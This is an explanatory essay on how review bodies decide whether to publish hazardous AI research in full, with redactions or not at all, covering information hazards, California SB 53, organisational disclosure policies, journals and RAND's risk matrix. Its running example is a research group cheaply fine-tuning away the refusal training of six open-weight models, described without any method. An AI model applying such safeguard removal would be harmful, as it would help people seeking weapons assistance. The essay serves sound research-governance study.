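# Publishing dangerous AI research in full, with redactions, or not at all

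## The three outcomes and what a release contains

Publication review in AI research is the practice of deciding, before a paper or model goes public, whether its contents could help somebody cause a catastrophe and, if so, how much of it to release. Most AI research doesn't raise this question. The field has strong norms of sharing. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) notes that these norms spread the benefits of research widely and let scientists build on one another's work. But a small share of results would also be useful to people who want to do serious harm. The person or group that decides how much of such a result to release is a *review body*, which can be a committee inside a company, one designated person, a university ethics board, a journal or a government panel.

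Suppose a university group finds a way to undo the safety training of *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Developers train these models to refuse requests for help with weapons. The group's procedure removes the refusals from all six models the group tried, for a few hundred dollars of computing time each. The manuscript comes with the training data, the code and the six altered models.

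The review body could choose *full publication*, in which the group releases everything a competent reader needs to repeat the work. It could choose *redacted publication*, in which the group reports that these safeguards can be removed cheaply from all six models but withholds specified content that could enable harm, here probably the data, training settings, code and altered models. Or it could choose *refusal*, in which the group does not publish, either permanently or until conditions change (for example, until developers have a form of safety training that survives the procedure). A reasonable person could defend any of these for this manuscript. Developers who rely on the safeguards need to know that they fail, and so do officials writing rules for open-weight models. But the method would also be useful to anyone who wants a model without safeguards.

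### Information hazards and catastrophic risk

The general name for the problem is *information hazard*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined in *Information Hazards* as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. True information, such as a working recipe, can't be corrected the way a false claim can.

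Bostrom sorted these hazards partly by the form the information takes. A data hazard is specific data, such as a blueprint or a pathogen's genetic sequence. An idea hazard is a general idea that can be dangerous without such detail, because a suitably prepared developer may be able to work out the rest. Sometimes just showing that something is possible makes a successful imitation more likely. An attention hazard can arise even when everything is already in print, because an adversary has countless ways to do harm and benefits when someone points to the potent ones. In the example, the group's dataset is a data hazard, the sentence "safety training comes off for a few hundred dollars" is an idea hazard, and a newspaper story about it would add an attention hazard.

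Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, adapted the scheme to machine learning and asked which attackers each hazard helps. Finished software, which they called a product hazard, mostly helps people with little skill or a weak motive. Detailed information, models and code help people who have some technical ability but no access to good researchers. Attention helps people who had not realised that the technology could serve them. The remedies can conflict. Researchers who keep quiet about a possible misuse limit the attention hazard, but they may also prevent the public worry that would push companies to build defences against the software.

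Not every information hazard is catastrophic, and no threshold commands general agreement. California's legislators wrote one into law in September 2025. Under Senate Bill 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in an online archive of AI legislation, a *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model in one of these ways:

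- The model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so it would not cover the university group, and a journal editor can use it only as a guide to how much harm counts as catastrophic. Its threshold of 50 casualties is rather low for that purpose. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) discusses the same kind of research in terms of "civilisation-scale harm", which is many orders of magnitude greater. Two reviewers who both call a paper a catastrophic risk may therefore have very different amounts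 of harm in mind.

The statute also has an exclusion that bears directly on publication. It does not count a risk from information in a model's output if substantially similar information is already publicly accessible from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). The underlying question is *counterfactual availability*, or how soon others would have the information anyway. If three other groups are about to publish the same procedure, refusing to publish it achieves little.

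### The parts of a release

The parts of the example manuscript differ a good deal in how they help and whom they help. The Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, academics and civil-society groups, advises researchers to consider each component of a machine-learning project for release separately and to different degrees. The table divides the manuscript into seven parts. Its middle column describes each part's *safety value*, the reduction in risk that others can achieve with that information.

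| Part | What a defender gains | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Claim that something works | A warning, and a reason to test one's own systems | Knowledge that the goal is within reach |
| Results | The size of the problem, the systems affected, the defences that held | A list of the softest targets, and a standard for judging a copy |
| Method description | Enough to judge the claim and begin on countermeasures | A direction to search in, with the dead ends removed |
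| Training details | The means to repeat the work and find out why it happens | The recipe, without the months of trial and error |
| Data | A check for errors; material for building detectors | An ingredient that may be slow to collect, or dangerous in itself |
| Code | An exact record of what the researchers did | Less need for engineering skill |
| Weights (the trained parameters) | Direct tests on the dangerous system | The capability itself, ready to run |

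*Training details* are information on how developers made a model: the data, the objectives and rewards, the architecture, the settings, the computing power and the procedure. A paragraph that describes the dataset is a training detail, but the dataset itself is a separate file that the group can release or keep. Training code contains many of the details even if the paper omits them, so if a review body cuts the settings from an appendix but leaves the code online, readers can still get the settings from the code.

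The table is ordered roughly by how much effort each item saves an imitator. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (Hagendorff, 2019) sets out a similar scale with eight grades of availability: an idea, a concept paper, pseudocode (a program outlined in plain steps), a detailed paper, training data, trained models, source code and a ready-made product. The less detail is released, the more technical expertise a third party needs. Hagendorff's ranking of source code above trained models is debatable, because which one helps more depends on what the likely attacker lacks. If a model took months to train on thousands of chips, the weights are the expensive part and the code is comparatively easy to rewrite. For a small model, good code may be all that anyone needs. The Partnership on AI similarly notes that code that trains a model on a single graphics processor has far less potential for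 misuse than code that scales easily to hundreds.

Researchers who release only part of their work have withheld different parts. In 2019 Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built Pluribus, a program that beat professionals at six-player poker, and released only pseudocode because they judged that the risk of releasing the code outweighed the benefits. According to Hagendorff, they wanted to protect online poker players and companies. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), a study of fine-tuning that makes an AI agent's rare failures easier to forecast, released the training and evaluation code and the configurations but withheld the trained artefacts, including the small sets of added weights that carry the fine-tuning. Since the base models are open-weight and have at most 8 billion parameters, a competent reader could presumably train those weights again, so withholding them would delay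 an attacker more than deny access. That mattered little in this case, because the fine-tuning made leaks of passwords and similar failures less likely and added no new capability.

Reviewers most easily overlook the claim itself. A redacted paper still reveals that the method works, so Bostrom's idea hazard remains. The Partnership on AI likewise warns that in some cases merely announcing a new level of capability could be dangerous. Visible concealment, such as a notice that the journal has removed the training settings, can make this worse by showing readers where to look. Bostrom observed that an adversary who discovers an attempt to hide an idea may infer that the idea is valuable and invest more in pursuing it.

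Navaie proposes choosing what to keep by separating transparency about evidence from transparency about capability. He compares this to how drug companies publish trial protocols, adverse event data and statistical analysis plans, but not synthesis routes. Under this principle, the university group would publish how it tested the six models, what it counted as a success and where the procedure failed, but withhold the procedure itself.

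The principle is a good one when the two kinds of information can be separated, which is not always possible. Someone who doubts the group's result will want to run the altered models, and those models are both the evidence and the capability. The overlap is clearest in research on defences. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out graded options for what a company tells outside evaluators about its safeguards. At the lowest level, the company provides a general list of safety mechanisms. Middle levels cover error rates and the design of its filters, and the highest covers the exact thresholds, the classifier's weights and the data used to train it. Each increase in detail helps an evaluator judge the safeguards better but would also help an attacker get around them.

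### What, when and to whom

Deciding whether to publish involves several choices. Whittlestone and Ovadya, drawing on practice in biology and computer security, separated the *content* of a release (what goes out) from its *timing* (when) and its *distribution* (to whom). Redaction is a choice about content. Ovadya and Whittlestone set out the options for timing and distribution in their longer paper.

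On timing, a group can release the work immediately or set a later date so that others can prepare. It can also hold the work and reassess the risk periodically, for instance every two months, or wait for an event such as another team publishing the same technique. Another option, which involves both content and timing, is to release weaker versions before stronger ones, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-2 in 2019. On distribution, a group can publish to everyone, decide on requests one at a time, clear certain people or organisations in advance for material at a given level of risk, or share within an informal circle of trusted laboratories. Releasing sensitive material only to approved people under stated conditions is called *managed access*.

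Keeping the choices apart clears up some arguments about publication. A critic may object that refusing to publish leaves developers ignorant of a flaw in their own models. That objection is about distribution, and the university group could answer it by sending the complete manuscript to the developers of the six models while publishing nothing. Computer-security researchers routinely do something similar. Under coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells the software's maker before telling the public, so only the timing and audience change, not the content. The Partnership on AI points out that this method transfers imperfectly to AI because many hazards, such as people's inability to spot a convincing fake video, have no maker who could be notified and issue a patch.

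Critics of redaction may say that it only delays harmful use, and they are often right. The Partnership on AI concedes that restricted releases will in many cases not prevent it permanently. Such releases do make the work harder to copy, which reduces the number of people able to copy it and may give defenders time to prepare. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how defenders would use it, and a review body can ask them.

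The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof notes in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019) that researchers can always release work later but cannot recall it once it is out. Taken alone, this favours waiting in every doubtful case, but Crootof warns that a strict precautionary rule would hold back beneficial work along with the dangerous. Whittlestone and Ovadya also caution that reduced openness can leave control over AI advances with a few wealthy research groups and nations.

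### Where the three-way division comes from

The Partnership on AI took the three outcomes from the way the United States government handles classified information. Officials with the training and legal authority to decide may release a document in whole, release it in part with redactions, or not release it at all. The Partnership put partial release forward as a strategy to explore and did not claim to know how well it would work for machine learning. Redaction may protect AI research less well than it protects government documents. No experiment can recover an informant's blacked-out name, but another laboratory may rediscover a training recipe by experiment, because the recipe is a fact about how models behave. Rediscovery that starts from the published parts is called *reconstruction*.

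Ordinary papers also blur the division between full and redacted publication, because full publication, strictly defined, may be uncommon even where nobody fears misuse. Whittlestone and Ovadya pointed out that few researchers always publish runnable systems, and that many leave out models, data or source code needed for a straightforward replication, often for practical or commercial reasons. Navaie provides weak further evidence. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, which he coded alone, one met his marker for transparency and disclosure (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 40.4%).

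A redaction, unlike an ordinary omission, comes with a reason and a record of it. Senate Bill 53 requires both. It obliges developers to publish certain safety documents but lets them redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A developer that redacts a document must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the underlying concern permits, and keep the complete text for five years. The justification matters because readers can't tell from the gap alone whether it protects the public or a trade secret.

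Many proposals distinguish more than three levels of release. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) summarises a workshop where participants favoured sharing general insights widely and reserving detailed scenarios and parameters for trusted technical bodies. Some argued for varying the level of detail according to a recipient's security clearance or legal mandate. Participants also suggested that the structure of a risk model is often more useful to others than its raw numbers, which may be more sensitive. Where that is true, defenders lose little if the numbers are redacted.

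Navaie's scale has four levels: public release, public release with redactions, controlled access for vetted outsiders, and delayed release, in which researchers announce now that they are holding something back and publish it once the risk has fallen or defences exist. He presents the scale as a ladder, but redaction limits what is released, controlled access limits who sees it, and delay determines when, so one paper can combine all three. The university group could publish its findings today without the recipe, give the recipe to the developers of the six models, and commit to a date on which a new committee will consider making it public.

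## Who reviews the work and at what stage

Review can happen at any point between a project's proposal and its release, and the later it happens, the less a reviewer can change. The university group that found a cheap way to strip the safety training from six open-weight models could have faced questions before its first experiment, when it showed early results to colleagues, when it drafted the paper, or when it uploaded a *preprint*, a public draft that researchers post before a journal has assessed it. A journal editor would probably have seen the work last.

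### From proposal to release

| Stage | Who could review | What they can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Funder, university, project leader | Whether the work happens, on which models and data, and what it leaves behind |
| Experiments | Project leader, security staff | Which further results come into existence, and who can reach them |
| Draft | Internal committee, ethics board, outside experts | Content, timing and audience of the release |
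| Preprint | Staff of the preprint server | Whether that server hosts the paper |
| Journal or conference | Editors and peer reviewers | The final wording, and whether the paper gets the venue's endorsement |
| After release | Hosts of the files | Warnings to later readers |

At the proposal stage, a reviewer can still prevent hazardous material from being created. The group could agree to test its procedure on one small, weak model, or to count how many refusals disappear and then delete the altered copies. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley report in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* that many participants in a simulated review favoured stepping in this early and thought it might be better not to start a project with serious expected harms than to fund it and then withhold the results.

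Few people are well placed to judge a proposal. The National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) records a workshop on computer-based biology where speakers disagreed about who should do it. Girish Patangay of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, which funds research and builds models, said funders analyse risks less effectively than the researchers who know the systems. Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan agreed that researchers are the experts on their own work, but said they are often unaware of its dangers. He had not known of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty banning such weapons, until he joined a US government biosecurity board. A proposal review therefore probably needs someone who understands misuse as well as someone who understands the method.

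Approving a project at the start isn't enough, because experiments can produce unexpected results. An earlier security policy from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and other dangerous behaviour, called for reassessing each project at every stage of its life and widening access in small steps. Access to some products can't be widened gradually. Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory told the workshop that a person either has access to a biological design system or does not, and that developers lose control of it once anybody has access.

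When a draft exists, the review body can read exactly what an outside reader would, and it can still change the content, timing and audience. It also faces pressure from authors who have finished the work and want credit for it. Participants in the simulated review added that news leaks can force a decision before an organisation is ready. Once the preprint is public, the review body has very few options left. Jennifer Gibson of Dryad, a repository for research data, suggested attaching notices to public data that later turns out to be problematic. Such notices would help a careful scientist but do little to stop someone who wants to use the data to cause harm.

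### Procedures inside research organisations

Conjecture, an AI company that works on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), published its unusually detailed *Internal Infohazard Policy* in 2022. The policy assigns every project one of three disclosure levels. Staff may share a *secret* project only with named individuals and a *private* project only with named groups. They may share a *public* project with anyone, though the company still asks them to use discretion.

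Each secret or private project has an access document that lists who knows about it and which facts they may share more widely. The chief executive acts as coordinator, has access to all these projects, and settles doubtful cases. To add someone to a secret project, a member asks the project leader, then gives everyone on the list a chance to object. If anyone objects, the coordinator decides. The coordinator can also veto an addition that everyone else supports. By default, members discuss secret and private work aloud and avoid putting it in writing where they can.

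The lists are needed because a company that tells everyone everything should expect a leak, even if it trusts each employee. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping all of the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is 74%. At 95% each it falls to 21%, and at 90% to 4%. These figures assume that people leak independently of one another, which is a simplification, but the risk still rises as more people know the secrets.

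Conjecture's policy covers only information that could speed up progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Within that scope, it is strict enough that staff may not even reveal that the company is interested in an already published technique for training networks faster. But a review under this policy might well miss the hazard in the university group's manuscript, since removing a model's refusals makes the model more willing to help without making it more capable.

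The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit then looking for a theory of alignment, had adopted a simpler rule four years earlier. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018), its executive director, Nate Soares, announced that most results would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning they would stay inside MIRI unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit.

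Soares worried mainly that nobody can predict what a theoretical idea will lead to. An alignment result might resemble interval arithmetic, a way of calculating with upper and lower bounds, which keeps errors under control but doesn't make a computer any faster. Such a result would be safe to spread. Or it might resemble probability theory, which can't by itself recognise a picture of a cat but was central to the discovery of machine learning. A result like that might help people build more powerful systems years later, and its discoverers might not be able to tell which kind they had. Soares concluded that releases called for conservatism and potentially very long delays.

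Apollo Research uses the same names as Conjecture for its three privacy levels. Under its earlier policy, every new project began as secret, and the director chose the project's level after consulting whoever proposed it. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) keeps the central rule that new projects start at the highest privacy level and that lowering it requires justification. Apollo also redacts sensitive information from what it publishes, so its staff decide what a paper includes as well as who can read it.

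Anthropic has described its procedure for research papers only in outline. A staff member said in 2023 that the company treats no research area as automatically safe to publish, weighs each release's expected safety benefit against the risk of accelerating AI capabilities, and has a formal review for difficult cases. He declined to discuss the criteria in detail because he thought doing so would not be responsible. His worry is reasonable, but without those details outsiders can't check whether the company applies its criteria consistently.

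Anthropic's rules for its own safety reports are more explicit. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing Risk Reports on its models with some redactions, for example of details about its training methods. The company also aims to have credible outsiders review the reports. For the August 2026 report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), staff gave an instance of Claude Mythos 5, one of the company's own models, access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew.

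The resulting review took 24 minutes. One of its criticisms was that Anthropic had cut an informative incident entirely when it could have published an abstracted version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and printed them, but still left the incident out. A company's own model is a poor substitute for an independent reviewer, though this one, unlike ordinary readers, had access to the record behind the redactions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside audit of these reports, but had not done so as of that August.

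| Organisation | Starting point | Who decides | What wider release requires | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture | Secret, for any new technical or conceptual project that could conceivably advance capabilities | Coordinator and project leader | Consent of every project member; for public release, also a strong majority of trusted outsiders | Policy of July 2022, best read as a record of that time |
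| MIRI | Internal, for most results | The organisation, by explicit decision | Usually a specific expected safety benefit | History: rule of 2018 for a research programme since abandoned as the main focus |
| Apollo Research | Highest privacy level | The director, under the earlier policy | A successful case for a lower level | Current: restated in November 2025 |
| Anthropic, research papers | No stated default | Company staff, with formal review of hard cases | Safety benefit that outweighs the risk of acceleration | Described in 2023 |
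| Anthropic, Risk Reports | Publication with some redactions | The company, with external review as an aim | A decision that the detail is not sensitive | Current: version of July 2026 |

MIRI's rule is now mainly of historical interest because the work it protected is no longer the organisation's priority. By December 2020 Soares had written that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", and MIRI (2024) described policy and communications as likely to take priority over research. When the rule was new, Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quoted Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, who thought it useful if only because it would generate data on the consequences of such a step. It has generated little, since people who never saw the results can't easily tell whether MIRI's programme failed because it lacked outside criticism or because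 the problem was too hard.

### Defaults and the burden of proof

A review body needs a default rule for cases where it can't tell whether release would do more good than harm. In most of computer science, researchers publish unless somebody shows a strong reason not to. At Apollo, and at MIRI under its 2018 policy, the person who wants to publish has to give a reason for doing so. Two review bodies with different defaults could therefore be equally unsure about the same manuscript and reach opposite decisions.

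If the university group's reviewers think the paper would help both developers and attackers, but can't say which it would help more, a default of publication means the paper is published. Under a default of secrecy, the group withholds it until somebody names the defenders who need the method and explains what they would do with it. This requirement can be useful because "the field will benefit" is no longer enough, and the authors may discover that the defenders they have in mind need only the results.

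Defaults matter even more for work that nobody reviews. If a committee has time to review only five papers a year, the default determines what happens to the sixth.

The best argument for starting with secrecy is Crootof's point that nobody can take back a release, and Apollo gives the same reason for erring on the side of caution. MIRI had a less obvious argument. Soares wrote that its researchers held back from whole areas of thought because they worried about what their ideas might enable. At closed retreats, they reported that they could think more freely. The evidence comes from people inside the organisation, including Soares, so it doesn't prove much about research productivity. Still, it's plausible that a promise not to publish makes people less guarded.

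Soares also said he expected substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, to get scientific feedback and to show donors what their money bought. Outside researchers working on the same problems would lose a collaborator. The later an organisation decides to release a result, the less time others have to build on it and the more likely they are to have duplicated it already. In safety research, delay can also harm the public if the withheld result is a warning about systems already in use.

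A secrecy default is also stronger when many people can block release. At Conjecture, anyone can ask for a project to start as secret, and the coordinator must justify a refusal. Every member and the coordinator must agree before the project moves from secret to private. Before any private information becomes public, every member must agree again, and so must a strong majority of trusted outsiders. The first posting of the policy listed Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth as people Conjecture was considering for that role. *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), another posted version, keeps the requirement but omits the names.

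Such rules protect well against one reckless member, but they also give every overcautious member a veto. If six people work on a harmless project and each independently has a 10% chance of objecting, there is a 47% chance that at least one of them will block its release. In its earlier policy, Apollo partly addressed this by committing to actively try to publish everything it judged safe. A fixed date for reconsidering each withheld project would be firmer, because a commitment without a deadline is easy to postpone.

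Anthropic appears to avoid a default by weighing each case individually, but reviewers must still decide the close ones. Unless the company specifies who must persuade whom, they will decide those cases by habit.

### Simulated panels and ethics boards

All of these procedures leave the final decision mainly to insiders, who know the work but may also benefit from releasing or concealing it. Google DeepMind's publication delays, covered in a later section, raise the question of whether a company is protecting the public or its commercial lead. One response is to have a panel decide.

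In March 2019, shortly after OpenAI had withheld the trained weights of GPT-2, the Partnership on AI and OpenAI held a dinner where guests played the review panel of an imaginary technology company. They had to decide whether to publish the paper, code, training data and trained model for an invented advance with possible malicious uses. Depending on the group, the advance was in video synthesis, automated detection of software vulnerabilities, or conversation and reading comprehension. A Partnership working group later ran the same exercise.

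Leibowicz and colleagues do not report whether any group voted to publish or refuse. They report the considerations that the groups had in common:

- How likely and how serious is misuse, what resources would it take, and how far can good uses be separated from bad ones?
- How long would withholding the work delay others? Because other laboratories might publish similar results within months or years, several groups found it more realistic to talk of delay than of prevention.
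- What could defenders do with the delay, and could a small number of them act if they had advance notice?
- Could a change to the research design or to the publication plan alter the balance?

These are sensible questions, but they are hard to answer consistently (a scoring matrix from RAND, discussed in the next section, is one attempt). A survey after the dinner found the guests divided. Among 20 AI researchers, which the organisers called an unscientific sample, significant groups backed each of three positions: openness in almost all cases, review before publication, and sharing within trusted groups. They did agree that if the field restricted openness, it should standardise the rules rather than let every organisation invent its own. The exercise is weak evidence of how a real panel would vote with an author waiting and a competitor about to publish.

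In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) propose that AI companies give an ethics board oversight of model releases and publications. The board could write the company's information-hazard policy, review the risks of a particular paper, check a review done by others, or commission one from outside. They compare this role to that of an institutional review board, the committee that approves university research on human subjects, but with a broader remit covering safety and ethics in general. They also suggest that the board could advise the company's directors on research priorities, which would involve it before a hazardous result exists.

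How much a company review board would help depends on its members' expertise, time and resources, and on whether the company must follow its decisions. The record is mixed. DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures. Google dissolved an external advisory council one week after announcing it, following protests over some of its members. At Axon, a police-equipment company, nine of eleven ethics board members resigned after the company announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. If a board has no power to stop a company, the company can bypass it, and there is little the members can do except resign.

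In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues recommend drawing the review board from a laboratory's own safety and security teams. Researchers would complete a questionnaire about catastrophic risk before each publication or model release, and the laboratory would store findings in a private, time-stamped repository. The time stamps could ease a common objection to withholding by letting researchers prove later that they had a result first. Safety and security staff would have technical knowledge that an outside ethicist may lack, but they would work for the company whose paper they were judging.

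### Journals and conferences

Journals can provide independent review, and those of the American Society for Microbiology also consider security. The society created a Responsible Publications Committee after a dispute over two 2011 manuscripts on modified bird flu viruses. Editors flag papers that could be misused, and a varied group of experts discusses them. Imperiale told the National Academies workshop that the society had asked authors to change manuscripts but had so far rejected none on biosafety or biosecurity grounds.

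The committee may have rejected no papers because changes to the text were enough in every case, because truly dangerous manuscripts are rare, or because it was reluctant to reject anything. Without knowing how many papers it flagged and what changes it obtained, readers can't tell from the lack of rejections whether the committee works. In practice, ASM has influenced the content of papers but has not refused to publish any on these grounds.

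Imperiale thought the publication stage "way too late" to stop anything, and said that most people who do this kind of review don't really know what the concerns are. Researchers whose paper is rejected by a strict journal can try others until one accepts it. Valda Vinson of the journal *Science* also wanted risk assessment and access controls to come before submission, but Richard Sever of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Press said that journals can and should act as gatekeepers. He noted that bioRxiv and medRxiv, two preprint servers for biology and medicine, screen submissions for dangerous material and escalate the riskier ones. Preprint servers have an advantage over journals because the papers they screen may not yet be public, but their staff need the expertise to recognise a problem.

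Journals have even less control over what companies release. Several workshop participants noted that industry researchers have limited incentives to publish in traditional journals, and a company can release a model on its own website without an editor's permission.

Conferences, where much machine-learning research appears, rely partly on authors' own declarations. The paper checklist at NeurIPS, one of the largest, asks whether authors describe safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. The workshop's participants discussed manuscript checklists as one part of a longer chain of review, and the proceedings refer to the NeurIPS list. Such a question may prompt authors to think about a release they would otherwise have made carelessly. But authors assess themselves, usually after the work is done, and because the question concerns data and models, a paper whose main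 hazard is a written method could go unflagged.

The Alignment Journal, which began inviting submissions in 2026, can't contain information by refusing a paper, because it requires each submission to be publicly available on a standard preprint repository under the authors' names. Editors make exceptions for types of paper that the appropriate repository doesn't accept, but the journal states no exception for hazardous papers. The founders had earlier planned only to encourage preprints. They also planned to announce submissions publicly so that suitable reviewers could volunteer, and manuscripts under review now appear on the journal's homepage. This should improve the reviewing, but it would also draw attention to a hazardous paper before any editor had reached a decision.

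Its criteria favour full publication too. Editors and reviewers should value a paper less if others can't easily reproduce it from the method and materials provided. A reviewer also writes a public summary of each accepted paper, which should tell readers if authors haven't shared code or data. These are good rules for ordinary science, where an omission usually hides a weakness. But they would penalise a group that redacted its training details for safety as much as a careless one, unless the editors chose to take its reasons into account.

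The journal's eight senior editors, who settle policy and contentious cases by consensus, could still deny a hazardous paper their endorsement and some of the readers it brings. But they might never discuss the hazard, because the journal rejects attack and defence results without review if they don't engage with theory. The university group's manuscript could be rejected for that reason alone, when the complete recipe is already on a preprint server.

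## How reviewers weigh risk against safety value

A review body that finds a hazard in a manuscript still has to decide whether the danger outweighs the manuscript's value to defenders. The company procedures described above specify who decides and who has to persuade whom, but they leave the weighing mostly to judgement. Biosecurity researchers have tried to make the weighing more systematic, and one recent attempt produces a numerical score.

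### The RAND scoring matrix

The Meselson Center, which studies biological threats at the American research organisation RAND, needed a rule for its own papers. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure that ends in one of four recommendations. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and its authors expect to keep revising it. They wrote it for biosecurity, including the use of AI in biology, so reviewers of other AI research would have to adapt some of the questions.

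Research teams fill in two forms. The first, submitted with the project proposal, asks whether the work is likely to uncover a new type of information hazard, create a new instance of a known one or make an existing one worse. A team that answers no can stop there. Otherwise it describes the information, who could exploit it and the harm they could do. It also lists the benefits, including any way the information could help counter that same harm. The second form is more detailed, and the team completes it within eight weeks of starting work. The team returns to both forms at the end of the project, before releasing anything. The authors estimate that the first form takes under half an hour and the second about an hour.

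The score comes from eight questions on the second form:

1. The team scores four likelihood questions from 1 ("almost no chance") to 5 ("almost certainly"), and four consequence questions from 1 ("negligible impact") to 5 ("catastrophic impact").
2. It averages the likelihood scores and, separately, the consequence scores.
3. It converts each average into an "anchored" score for use on the matrix.
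4. It looks up the pair of anchored scores on a five-by-five matrix, where each cell belongs to one of four risk groups.
5. It reads off the advice for that group.

| Risk group | Disclosure risk | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Low | None | Do the research; no restriction |
| Intermediate | Some | Do the research; publish the results without hazardous content such as the methodology or sensitive datasets |
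| High | Major | Do the research; release nothing publicly, and share results only with selected people who need them |
| Critical | Major | Do not do the research |

A project with a likelihood score of 3 and a consequence score of 2 falls in the intermediate group, so the team would publish a redacted version that gives the findings without the method. For high-risk work, the advice amounts to not publishing and offering managed access instead. The center's leadership then considers the score alongside the team's written answers. In hard cases it can convene a board of internal and outside experts, but it keeps the final decision.

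The procedure has advantages over an unstructured discussion. A team has to name the attacker it is worried about before it has a finished paper to defend, and two reviewers who disagree can find the question on which their scores differ. But averaging the scores can hide an extreme answer. For example, likelihood scores of 1, 1, 1 and 5 average to 2. The matrix also has no axis for benefits, so two papers with the same risk score get the same recommendation from it, even if one would let developers fix a serious flaw and the other would help nobody. The team describes the benefits in words, and the leadership takes them into account.

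Small probabilities are harder to score. Atanda and colleagues took their likelihood scale from *ICD 203*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that sets standards for American intelligence analysts. The directive's scale has seven ranges, which the RAND team reduced to five by merging the two lowest and the two highest. The lowest score therefore covers everything up to 20%. That may be good enough for an analyst who wants to know whether an event will probably happen. But for a catastrophe, a 1% chance carries a hundred times the expected harm of a 0.01% chance, and both get the same score. Atanda and colleagues acknowledge this problem and warn that the matrix can put threats of little concern in the intermediate group because the imagined outcome is severe. They recommend extra care with unlikely but grave events, perhaps with a direct calculation of expected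 value.

The AI research at issue here usually carries a small chance of grave harm. Hardly any reviewer would say that a single paper has a 20% chance of leading to a catastrophe, so most manuscripts that raised the worry would tend to score 1 for likelihood and near the top for consequences. They would then get much the same advice, probably to publish without the method. Reviewers could use the matrix to separate these papers from harmless ones, but not to rank them against one another. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu examined risk matrices in public health and consider them useful for prompting discussion. But they also describe a theoretical result that a matrix can mislead when frequent harms are mild and severe ones are rare, which is probably true of AI misuse.

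Other biosecurity guidance offers less help with work done entirely on computers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit security organisation, publishes a screening procedure for research funders called *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity and Biosafety Risks* (2026). The funder first checks whether a proposal involves any laboratory work. If it doesn't, the funder has to use other guidelines, because NTI is still developing its own for that case.

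Wasil and colleagues drafted an unscored catastrophic-risk questionnaire for AI companies, in which researchers describe the possible misuses of their work, its effect on competition between developers, and the alternatives to full disclosure. To support this approach, they cite reviews of health care checklists, which found that even simple ones can help staff notice safety risks and can reduce fatal complications. They also warn that researchers may treat the questionnaire as a formality or use it to justify a decision they have already made. A numerical score could be abused in the same way, since the team that wants to publish supplies the numbers.

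### When disclosure helps defenders more than attackers

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, cover much of the benefit side missing from the matrix. They asked whether publishing a piece of research would, on balance, increase or reduce deliberate misuse. They left out the ordinary benefits of science, such as economic growth, and indirect dangers, such as military instability. A paper that helps attackers more than defenders could therefore still be worth publishing for other reasons.

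In their account, an attacker's gain depends on whether the attacker would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can absorb and apply it, which depends on how much skill, money and additional knowledge the work requires. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* gives the example of Al-Qaeda's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, who started an anthrax programme in 2001 after studying Western biomedical publications. The group copied methods from leading journals but got only as far as a rudimentary laboratory, and the planned attack never happened. Open papers guided the group's work but were evidently not enough for it to succeed.

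The people who gain most from a publication are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". This zone differs for each part of a release. A new insight mostly helps skilled groups who had nearly reached it, while code and trained weights help people with less skill or computing power. If the university group withholds its code but describes its procedure fully, it will mostly hinder less skilled people.

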